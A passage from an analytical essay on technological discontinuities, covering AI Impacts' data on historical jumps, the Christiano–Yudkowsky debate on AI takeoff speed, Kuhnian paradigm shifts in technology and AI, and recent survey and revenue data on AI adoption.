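| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

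Several of these jumps happened because a technology had to pass a threshold before it could compete for a record. A plane could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until it could fly about 1,600 miles. In 1903, the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners six years later, so it would have been only slightly ahead of the trend if it could have crossed the ocean. Planes got faster for sixteen years before one had the range to cross without stopping, and that plane was about four times as fast as the record liner. Similarly, an unpowered missile must travel at thousands of miles an hour to reach another continent, so the first one to get there was bound to break the speed record. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this.

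The atomic bomb and high-temperature superconductors both depended on new physics. Physicists had thought that superconductivity was impossible above about 30 kelvin, but within a year or so of the first surprising superconductivity in a ceramic, the record was above 90 kelvin.

Other jumps seem to have happened because someone wanted an extreme object. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its cargo holds, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The German army used the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, but the gun's shells carried little explosive and it could only hit city-sized targets. Earlier armies might have been able to build such a gun but had no reason to.

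Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Of the fifteen trends with at least one sharp change of rate, fourteen had at least one that came with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the change and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect progress to stay faster than it was before. But this is only a tendency, since nobody built anything taller than the pyramids for nearly four thousand years after them.

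### Famous inventions that did not jump

Many celebrated inventions, such as penicillin, don't appear in the table. AI Impacts looked for an effect of penicillin on syphilis, one of the main diseases it was first used to treat, and found no jump in US cases or deaths. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. The previous drug already worked, and penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that it was much less unpleasant to take.

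The printing press made books much cheaper, but the earlier switch from parchment to paper had apparently done the same, so the new fall in price was not a clear break with the trend. The press more visibly sped up the growth of book production, cutting its doubling time from 104 years to 43.

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have put the amount of cotton cleaned per person 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the earlier data are too poor to be sure. US cotton production grew just as quickly before the gin as after it. Telecommunications capacity also grew smoothly, both in how much data cables could carry across the Atlantic and in a broader measure that combines capacity with distance.

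The inventions may still have been important despite these results. AI Impacts could only test measures for which data existed, and penicillin might have caused a jump in progress against some other disease or in patients' comfort.

### Why the counts are not a base rate

About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. That figure is not a good estimate for technologies in general, because the researchers chose trends they suspected would contain jumps.

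Any list of breakthroughs will make large jumps look too common, because it starts with the cases that people remember. Suppose 30 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and people notice 20 of those and wrongly suspect another 40. A researcher who checks all 60 suspects will find jumps in a third of them, although the true rate is 3%. AI Impacts recognises this problem and calls its result a "loose upper bound".

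*A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on LessWrong, tries to avoid picking technologies because they jumped. It starts with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. Its author judged that 12 of them had a big jump, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large, robust one. That gives 4 in 50, or 8%. In the comments, a member of AI Impacts noted that the group had investigated eight of the technologies and found large, robust jumps in three, so the guess of a third seems reasonable. But the 12 are one person's quick judgments, based mostly on Wikipedia articles. Broad entries such as robotics also have many more chances to contain a jump than a single measure does.

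A true base rate may not exist, because nobody can list all the measures of technology. If explosive power per kilogram jumps, so does explosive power per kilogram per crew member, and one could invent such measures forever. Grace therefore gives more weight to the number of events than to the number of jumps.

The results also depend on which curves the researchers fit. AI Impacts used the sizes of Royal Navy warships as a stand-in for the earlier trend in all ships. Those sizes grew along something close to a hyperbola, the kind of curve Roodman fitted to world output. Measured against a hyperbola, the Great Eastern's jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13, and none of the warships jumped ahead of the trend. But that curve implied infinitely large ships by around 1870, so a ship of any size built at that time could not have been much further ahead of it than the Great Eastern was.

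I think we can still conclude that large jumps happen but are uncommon. Even in a sample chosen to contain them, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, and a typical trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year. A forecast that ignored them would nearly always have been right about the next year, but they made up about 14% of all progress, so the errors would be larger over long periods. The yearly rate is also an average that includes centuries when little changed. Most of the jumps came after 1800, perhaps only because the data are better.

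### Thresholds of usefulness

The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its trend and changed very little. A technology that stays on its trend can still change a lot when steady improvement makes it useful for something new.

Suppose an electric van's range starts at 50 km and grows by 10% a year, and delivery firms will only buy one that can finish a day's round. If every round is 150 km, nobody buys a van for eleven years and then every firm wants one in the twelfth, even though the batteries improved no faster that year. If the rounds vary from 60 to 400 km, demand spreads over about twenty years. Smooth progress has sudden effects when many users need the same level of performance. Flying across the Atlantic was an extreme case because every plane had to cover the same distance.

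Scott Alexander gives an AI version in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Researchers who later find the right measure would see the same rate of progress in both years.

Whether a change is sudden also depends on who experiences it. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* asks whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs, who saw none of the incremental improvements that European shipbuilders had made before the ships arrived.

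### Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have long disagreed about whether AI progress will be gradual or abrupt. Christiano expects gradual but still very fast progress, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Yudkowsky expects fairly ordinary growth until someone builds an AI that crosses a critical threshold, after which it could take over within days or less.

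Christiano mainly argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because the slightly worse one would already be very valuable. He thinks single insights have rarely caused huge leaps, and that progress is most likely to be smooth on measures that many people are trying to improve.

AI Impacts' data partly support him. Trends in features that are not a product's main purpose, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The six measures closest to a product's main purpose had only two jumps in total, neither of them large. But six is a small sample, and the classification is debatable. AI Impacts evidently counted the speed of transatlantic messages as only a feature, although speed was the main reason to send a telegram.

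Yudkowsky replies that an earlier version can have 95% of the technology and much less than 10% of the effect. Chimpanzee brains are very similar to human ones, but chimpanzees have not come close to reaching the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build rockets, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems and will exploit partial success. This is a good reason to expect AI progress to be smoother than evolution, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's narrower point that a small change in design can produce a very general ability.

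Gradualists and Yudkowsky also draw different lessons from nuclear technology. A gradualist can point out that the bomb was not an abrupt improvement in cost. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains that Yudkowsky's analogy is instead about how a pile of uranium suddenly changes from almost inert to extremely reactive. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom causes an average of k others to split. After 10,000 rounds, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size if k is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold.

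Growth can still be slow above the threshold. At k = 1.001, doubling takes about 693 rounds. That takes minutes in a nuclear pile, but if each round were a month of AI research, it would take 58 years. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds only if the rounds are very short or k rises well above 1. He can argue for either, since AI might do research much faster than people, but the analogy alone doesn't establish either one.

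Christiano's argument also has a weakness, because people can build the slightly worse version only if they see the opportunity. A few years before the atomic bomb, most physicists didn't think one was possible, so nobody had considered and rejected a cheaper, weaker bomb. AI is different because large companies are already looking for every profitable improvement. I think this and the rarity of large jumps favour Christiano's view of how capabilities will improve. They are much weaker evidence about the effects, since Yudkowsky could accept a perfectly smooth graph of capabilities and still expect a sudden catastrophe when they cross a threshold.

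The two did find something to bet on, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Yudkowsky gave this a 16% chance and Christiano thought it less likely. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal-level results in July 2025, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). This favours Yudkowsky only slightly, because he also thought it would probably not happen. The results also don't show that progress was abrupt, since an AI had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier.

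### New AI benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks are too new to test for jumps. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points, and even two give a very uncertain trend. Its study of AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the current period of AI research in 2012, had only two years of earlier competition results. AlexNet was a few years ahead of that short trend. Chess is a rare exception, because ratings of the best programs go back to 1984. They show no jump of ten years or more.

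Suppose the best score on a new benchmark is 2% at launch, 5% after six months and 40% after a year. If the first two scores are extended in a straight line, the last gain represents almost six years of progress in six months, which puts the final score more than five years ahead of the trend. If they are extended exponentially, it is less than eight months ahead. Two earlier scores are too few to tell which trend is right. Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that current systems fail, so a rapid rise from near zero may only mean that steadily improving systems have reached the difficulty of the test.

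Older measures don't solve this problem if they don't track the ability that matters. In the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, several people argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, continued the existing trend in predicting text. One of them pointed out that it could still have been a jump in reasoning or writing code, which are closer to what people care about but had no comparable record of past progress.

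Measuring jumps in years also makes them hard to find in a field that moves quickly. Another commenter imagined a secret AI project costing $1 trillion when the largest known ones cost about $100 million. That ten-thousandfold increase would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend at the time. If a quantity grows tenfold every year, it has to increase ten-billion-fold at once to count as a ten-year jump. For AI it would make more sense to measure jumps in months, but this requires frequent scores on the same test over several years, and systems often reach the top of a benchmark sooner than that.

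## Can a trend be trusted across a paradigm shift?

Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress makes sense only if the same scale fits both the old and new technologies. Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known reason to doubt that it always does. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a mature science sometimes replaces its methods and its standards of success together. If technologies change in the same way, a forecaster who extends a trend past such a change may be projecting a measure that nobody will care about any more.

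### Normal science and revolutions

Kuhn defined paradigms as achievements that "for a time provide model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". Newton's *Principia* is one of his examples. It contained general laws and worked applications that later physicists imitated when they met new problems.

Most research is what Kuhn called normal science, which takes place within a paradigm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he compared it to solving puzzles because researchers expect a solution to exist and already know roughly what it will look like. They don't test the basic theory, and they ignore anomalies (results that don't fit) or explain them away if they can. A crisis begins when enough troublesome anomalies build up to disrupt ordinary work, for example by casting doubt on a widely used instrument. Researchers then look for a new paradigm,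 and if they adopt one, a scientific revolution has taken place.

Even someone who accepts all this will find it hard to predict a revolution. Kuhn thought scientists have no rules for deciding how much an anomaly matters, so two well-informed researchers can reasonably disagree about whether their field is in crisis.

Kuhn called the theories on either side of a revolution incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. A revolution changes, among other things, the standard for a good answer. Many of Newton's contemporaries thought his account of gravity was poor because it gave no mechanism by which one body could pull on another. After his theory became the model to imitate, physicists stopped asking for a mechanism. When Coulomb proposed a similar equation for electric charges, they counted the similarity in its favour.

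Concepts change too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* points out that in Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, the Sun was a planet and the Earth was not. Copernicus reversed this. A chart of known planets would therefore have fallen from seven (including the Sun and the Moon) to six, although astronomers could still see all the same objects.

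The planet chart illustrates the argument against extrapolation. A trend needs a measure, and researchers choose measures that suit their current problems and concepts. A revolution changes those problems and concepts, so the old measure may become meaningless or stop tracking what people want. Either way, the old trend is a poor guide to progress under the new paradigm.

### How much of this survives the critics

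In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson (not the Davidson who wrote about explosive growth) thought that strong versions of incommensurability were incoherent. He argued that we can say two points of view differ only if we can place both on a common system of coordinates, in which case they are not so different after all. He noted that Kuhn himself was "brilliant" at describing the old science in modern language.

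Kuhn usually replied that incommensurable theories can still be compared, even though some terms in one have no exact translation in the other. This is a fair defence of what he meant, but it abandons most of the claim that an opponent of extrapolation needs. *A Davidsonian argument against incommensurability* (2002) goes further, concluding that some objections to Davidson are formally correct but barely weaken his argument. If a historian can describe both sides of a revolution in one language, a forecaster can usually find a measure that applies to both.

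Other critics thought Kuhn had exaggerated how rare and dramatic revolutions are. Stephen Toulmin argued in 1970 that scientists revise their basic ideas far more often than Kuhn supposed, including during normal science. Ludwik Fleck, a bacteriologist whose work influenced Kuhn, had already described changes in meaning as gradual and continuous. If they are right, any long trend has already continued through many small revolutions, which is a reason to trust it a little more.

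But the historical objections also imply that surprises are more likely. The discovery of DNA's structure transformed biology without a prior crisis. It came out of ordinary research, and its importance was clear because the double helix immediately suggested how genes are copied. A forecaster waiting for anomalies to pile up would have missed it.

Kuhn's own account also suggests that a paradigm shift need not break every trend, and that numerical measures are the most likely to survive. He held that a new theory must keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems, though it may lose some power to explain. For example, astronomers before and after Copernicus wanted to know where Mars would be next month, and they could compare predictions in degrees.

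So the argument against extrapolation is weaker than it first appears, but part of it holds. A forecaster should prefer measures that people would still care about after the methods changed. Even on a good measure, progress may be faster or slower afterwards, since neither Davidson's argument nor Toulmin's shows that the new methods will advance as fast as the old.

### From science to technology

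Kuhn wrote in his preface that he had discussed the role of technological advance only in occasional asides, but others soon applied his ideas to technology.

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the economist Giovanni Dosi defines a technological paradigm as a standard pattern for solving a chosen set of problems, based on particular scientific principles and materials. A trajectory is the path of normal improvement within that pattern. For example, once engineers had settled on silicon chips, they knew for decades that the next step was to make the components smaller. That focus also made them likely to overlook other approaches.

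Dosi's account explains why trends within a paradigm can be so regular. It is much less useful for predicting the next paradigm, and Dosi doubted that anyone could rank competing technological paths before trying them.

Edward Constant, a historian of technology, found a case in which engineers did see a change coming. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), he introduced the term "presumptive anomaly" for cases where the current technology still works well, but science implies that it will fail under future conditions or that something different would work much better. In Kuhn's account, by contrast, a crisis starts with things that have already gone wrong.

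In the late 1920s, piston engines and propellers were still improving quickly. But aerodynamic theory implied that streamlined planes could fly much faster, at speeds where propellers would become inefficient. The reason is that the tip of a propeller spins while also moving forward with the plane, so it always travels faster than the plane does. Take a propeller three metres across that turns 1,400 times a minute. Its tips move at about 790 km/h from spinning alone. At an altitude of 10 km, where the speed of sound is about 1,080 km/h, the tips reach that speed when the plane is flying at

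√(1,080² − 790²) ≈ 740 km/h.

Propellers lose efficiency rapidly around that point. Frank Whittle patented a jet engine in 1930, and a German jet first flew in 1939.

The turbojet is the best example of predicting a paradigm shift from causes, and the trend in speed records could not have produced that prediction. But Constant chose a case that worked. Engineers have also acted on presumptive anomalies that led to no paradigm shift. IBM spent years developing superconducting computers, partly because it expected silicon to run into limits, and dropped most of the project in 1983 while silicon kept improving. Nobody has counted how many such predictions fail for each one that succeeds, so the turbojet doesn't show how far to trust the next prediction.

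Carlota Perez works on a much larger scale. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she divides the period since 1771 into five revolutions, which begin respectively with Arkwright's cotton mill (1771), the railway locomotive *Rocket* (1829), Carnegie's steel works (1875), the Ford Model T (1908) and Intel's first microprocessor (1971). In each, investors pour money into the new technology until a financial bubble bursts. After that, institutions adapt and the benefits spread more widely.

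The gaps between Perez's starting dates for technological revolutions are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, an average of 50. That average would put the next revolution in 2021, close to ChatGPT's release in 2022. But if the gaps are random draws from a bell curve, the standard 95% range for the next gap is 2 to 98 years, which puts the next revolution anywhere between 1973 and 2069. The starting dates also depend on her judgment about which inventions belong together. Perez counts AI as a continuation of the computing revolution, but someone else could use her scheme to count it as a sixth revolution.

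Her sequence of boom, crash and wider use is a more useful prediction than her dates, because an observer can check it while a revolution is under way. But it gives little indication of how long each stage will take.

### Propellers and jets

The opposite argument is that forecasters don't need to know which paradigm comes next. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave an extreme version in 1983. According to Fisher and Severini, he thought we could be more certain that runaway technological progress would come than about which technical processes would produce it.

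Plane speed records show that a trend can survive a change of method. The table below gives the official record for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power. The last column projects speeds at a steady growth rate of 5.2% a year, the rate between the propeller records of 1913 and 1939.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record (km/h) | Propeller trend (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin | Propeller | 204 | 204 |
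| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 755 | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 | 1,020 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 | 1,780 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 | 2,800 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 | 4,870 |
| 2026 | None faster | | 3,530 | 60,400 |

Someone in 1939 who knew nothing about jets could have extended the trend in propeller plane speeds and been nearly right for 1956. A propeller expert who predicted that speeds would level off near 800 km/h would have been right only about propeller planes, because jets went faster. The first jet record was slightly below the old trend, so the switch to jets did not begin with a jump in speed.

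Then planes stopped setting new speed records. Extrapolated to 2026, the trend gives a speed well above the roughly 40,000 km/h a spacecraft needs to escape the Earth. Faster planes had become extremely hot and expensive, and missiles and satellites could do much of the military work that had justified them. The trend had continued through one paradigm shift, but that did not guarantee it would continue through another. The propeller trend did not indicate when it would end, although the cost and heating problems could have.

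Growth in computing power has lasted longer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil counts five types of hardware since the 1890 US census: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors, and chips. He plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, and finds that the number doubled about every three years before 1950 and every year by 2000. On his chart, each type took over as the previous one approached its limits.

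The record is less smooth than Kurzweil suggests. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) found enormous growth overall but a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronics began to replace moving parts. A forecast made in 1935 from mechanical calculators would have been far too low. The later changes to transistors and then to chips left no break of that size.

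Some of the regularity since then also came from growing research effort. Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A steady trend can therefore hide rising research spending, and it may slow when companies stop increasing that spending, even if the technology has not reached a physical limit.

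### Kurzweil's cascade and Modis's ceiling

Kurzweil generalises from computing to what he calls "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before. Modis's early research supplied many of the historical milestones in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, so the two use much of the same data, but they disagree about how the data fit together.

Suppose that each technology improves some measure tenfold before it levels off, and that a new one takes over every ten years. The measure then grows about 26% a year over the long run, even though each technology eventually stalls. Growth falls to about 12% a year if the next technology takes twenty years to arrive, or if it arrives on time but offers only a threefold gain. The overall trend depends on the size and timing of future inventions, and no amount of data on the present technology can determine either.

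Modis thinks that everything subject to competition eventually faces limits or diminishing returns. Suppose that the first technology still gives a tenfold gain, but each later gain is the square root of the one before: 3.2-fold, then 1.8-fold, then 1.3-fold. The total gain is

10^(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 10² = 100,

however many technologies follow. The cascade then forms one large S-curve with a ceiling at 100 times the starting value. After the first technology, the measure has already covered half the distance to that ceiling on a logarithmic scale, but a forecaster looking back would have seen only strong growth.

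Modis is right that a cascade can have a ceiling, and Kurzweil is right that the limits of one technology don't show where that ceiling is. Both overreach when they treat their preferred curve as a law. Kurzweil extends his back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, and counts the origin of life and the evolution of brains as steps on the same path as microchips. His curve depends heavily on which milestones he chose, and someone who chose others could get a different curve. Fisher and Severini make a similar complaint about Modis, whose S-curves assume the natural limit they are supposed to reveal. They call forecasting on this scale "pre-paradigmatic" in Kuhn's sense, because the people who do it share no framework for testing their claims.

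The idea that a trend continues because new technologies replace old ones is more believable for a narrow measure such as calculations per dollar, where we can list the technologies that took over and ask whether a successor is in sight.

### Paradigm changes in AI

AI has replaced its main methods several times in about forty years. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Vasant Dhar, uses Kuhn's idea of paradigms to organise this history and identifies a bottleneck behind each change.

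From the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, the leading approach to AI was the expert system, a program that applies rules written by people. One rule might link a patient's pallor to a likely cause. Writing the rules could take specialists and programmers years or even decades. Rules that worked individually often gave bad results when combined with many others, and the programs made errors of common sense. Researchers then turned to statistical learning, in which a program works out the relationships from examples.

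This is the closest AI has come to a crisis in Kuhn's sense, because the problems made ordinary work harder the further it went. The shift also fits his claim about changing standards. Builders of expert systems wanted to reproduce an expert's reasoning, and found the results hard to evaluate. Researchers in statistical learning judged a program mainly by its predictions. Because the two groups had no common measure, we can't say whether measured progress sped up or slowed down when the field changed. A trend based on counting hand-written rules, for example, would have become useless.

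The change to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had a different cause. Statistical programs needed people to describe the raw data for them, such as by noting "inflammation" in a medical scan, whereas deep networks could learn useful descriptions from the images themselves. Having to describe data by hand was a known nuisance more than a crisis, and most computer-vision researchers were still making progress with the older methods in 2012.

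The ImageNet competition measured progress in the same way before and after the shift to deep learning. Programs had to name the object in a photograph, and an answer counted as wrong if the right name was not among the program's five guesses. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 the deep network AlexNet cut it to 16.4%, and by 2015 the winner's rate was 3.6%. The error rate fell by about 9% in the one year before the shift and by about 40% a year in the three years after it. One earlier interval is a weak baseline, but the difference is large, and the earlier trend apparently did not continue.

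The next change was the transformer, a network design from 2017 that relates all the words in a passage to each other. Today's language models use it. It arrived without a crisis, while researchers were steadily improving earlier designs. Its effect on the trend was moderate. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the transformer contributed the equivalent of roughly two years of such progress.

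Dhar treats pre-trained models as a distinct paradigm. These models learn from huge amounts of general text before anyone applies them to a task. They changed what people expected from AI because one model could now do jobs that had each needed a separate program. But the methods developed continuously from deep learning, so Toulmin's picture fits this period better than Kuhn's.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Complaints that larger models were bringing smaller gains became common only later that autumn, so the work can't have begun as a response to a crisis. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam in a single attempt, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Gains in ordinary writing were much smaller or absent. Measured progress therefore sped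 up sharply in mathematics, which suited the new training because a program can check the answers, but hardly at all in some other areas.

Only the first of these changes looked much like a crisis, so the absence of a crisis now is weak evidence about whether another change is near. The changes also varied in how much they affected measured progress. Extending the ImageNet trend in 2011 would have produced a forecast that was too pessimistic, while extending the trend in language-model efficiency through 2017 would have produced a fairly small error.

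AI also has an example of what philosophers call Kuhn-loss, where a new paradigm can't do something the old one could. An expert system could list the rules that led to a diagnosis. Deep networks are much better at perception but, as Dhar says, worse at explanation. Test scores improved continuously through this change, but a chart of how easily people could check a program's reasoning would have shown a decline.

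Makrehchi treats the continued success of scaling laws as a sign that AI is still in a period of normal science. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as developers add data and computing power. This sign is useful but limited, because a formula can stay accurate even when what it predicts is no longer the main source of progress. The best-known scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word in a text, but o1's gains came mostly from further training on problems, which those formulas don't describe. Someone watching only next-word errors could have concluded that little changed in 2024.

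### Will language models have to be replaced?

Some researchers think today's language models are approaching a limit that more data and computing power won't remove. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Meta at the end of 2025 to develop systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

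LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the world. In talks in 2025, he estimated that a large language model trains on about 10^14 bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 2 megabytes a second its eyes have taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes,

about the same amount. The comparison shows that video is a plentiful source of data, but it doesn't establish that text is inadequate. Much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people write down mainly what they think is worth knowing. Developers also now train many language models on images and sound, so a shortage of information in text need not require a new paradigm.

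His other main argument is that errors build up. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a chance e of going irreparably wrong, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1% and n is 500, that probability is 0.7%.

The calculation is right, but it assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If the model corrects 95% of its errors, e falls to 0.05% and the chance of a correct answer rises to 78%. Models trained to reason do correct their own mistakes. The gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad included long written proofs, which would have been nearly impossible with an uncorrected error rate of 1% per piece. So the argument no longer works as a general limit, though errors that a model can't recognise still build up as LeCun describes.

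Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable on problems that differ from their training examples. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (2025), he relied on an Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which models trained to reason failed at larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. He pointed out that conventional programs have solved this puzzle for decades. Critics replied that the test partly measured whether models would write out a long answer, because n discs require 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Many models that fail to list all the moves can write a short program that does.

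Marcus counts this reply as support for his own view, with some justification, since a language model that writes and runs a program is combining a neural network with symbols. But if that combination counts as the new paradigm, it has already arrived. People who say a new paradigm is needed usually have in mind a long interruption in progress, and developers reached this one without such an interruption, by adding tools to language models.

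LeCun's claim is harder to accommodate this way, because he expects a different kind of model to take over. Even if he is right, the trend could continue, as it did when jets replaced propellers. It would stall only if language models stopped improving on the tasks that a forecast measures before any successor was ready. LeCun's arguments are about whether language models will stop improving. They give no reason to expect a long gap before a successor is ready, and his decision to start building one makes a long gap somewhat less likely.

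## Do computing and the internet make another revolution more likely?

Engineers developed the jet engine while propellers were still improving. Many people think inventors in almost any field are now much better placed to make that kind of leap than they were in 1930. Inventors have more technologies to build on, an internet that can deliver a product to billions of people, far more colleagues and money, and machines that may soon do some of the inventing. If these advantages have made revolutions more likely, counting past revolutions per century underestimates how often they will happen in the future.

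### More technologies and more inventors

One argument is based on the idea that each invention is a new combination of existing technologies. The economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical version in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). A set of n technologies has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the number of technologies from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900. Computing adds more workable combinations than most technologies do, because engineers can put a chip and software into almost anything.

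But people have never been short of combinations to try. If a country can test 1,000 pairs a year, it hardly matters whether 4,000 or 19,000 remain untested, unless inventors can tell which ones are promising. Similarly, in Weitzman's model, growth is eventually limited by how many ideas people have the resources to develop. Patent data are consistent with this. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn et al., 2015) examined US patents back to 1790 and found that the share introducing a new combination of technologies stayed roughly constant. The number of new combinations grew in line with the number of patents, while the number of possible pairs grew much faster.

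So having more technologies to combine helps mainly if there are also more people to test the combinations. The number of researchers has grown, but each now seems to achieve less. Bloom and colleagues, whose 2020 study measured the rising research effort behind computer chips, also studied the whole US economy. They divided the growth rate of productivity by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Since the 1930s, the effective number of researchers had risen about 23-fold while the growth produced per researcher had fallen about 41-fold, so productivity growth was about 56% of what it had been.

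This is strong evidence against expecting a revolution just because more people are trying to invent things, but weaker evidence about any particular field. In the economy as a whole, research effort grew by 4.3% a year and productivity by roughly 1.5%, so each 1% of extra effort came with about a third of a percent of progress. For chips, effort grew by 6.8% a year and density by 35%, or about 5% of progress for each 1% of effort. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but the same increase in effort came with far more improvement in chips. Applying the economy-wide figure to AI assumes that AI research is more like the average industry than like chip research.

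Investment in AI is also growing far faster than 4.3% a year. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. That could outpace the growing difficulty for a while. But difficulty rises with progress rather than time, so a field that spends faster also reaches its hard problems sooner.

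### Products that spread in months

New products can now reach people much faster than electricity did. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s. According to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and their share did not pass half until around 1920. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its release in November 2022. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million that October.

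ChatGPT spread quickly partly because companies had already spent about thirty years building the internet, and most people who wanted to try it already owned a connected phone or computer. A factory owner who wanted electric power, by contrast, had to buy motors and wiring. The next invention will spread as quickly only if it runs on the same equipment as ChatGPT. A new drug would still need clinical trials, and a new kind of reactor would still need permits and construction.

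Fast delivery also doesn't show that a product is important. Threads, a social network owned by Meta, gained 100 million sign-ups in five days in 2023, and nobody thinks it transformed the economy. How much people rely on a product matters more, and for AI the evidence on this is mixed. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. In a Goldman Sachs survey of American small businesses, described in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), the share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. All of those owners had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme,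 so they are probably keener on AI than most.

The US Census Bureau has a much larger survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2025, a widely shared chart based on it appeared to show large companies using AI less. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The share of firms with at least 250 employees that reported using AI rose from about 13% in September 2025 to 40.7% by October 2026. Much of that rise may come from a change in the survey question. In November 2025, the Bureau switched from asking only about AI used to produce goods or services to asking about AI in any business function. Reported use under the new question rose steadily from February to October 2026, so the apparent decline of 2025 did not last.

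Smaller firms use AI less. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, a Census working paper found that 18% of all firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Only 2% reported job cuts because of AI. These figures are compatible with the 69% because the surveys cover different firms and ask different questions. For the same reason, comparing one survey's figure for one year with another survey's figure for the next could suggest a false trend.

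Revenue is a better sign than user numbers that people value a product. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd points out that growth in the total speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, because Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold.

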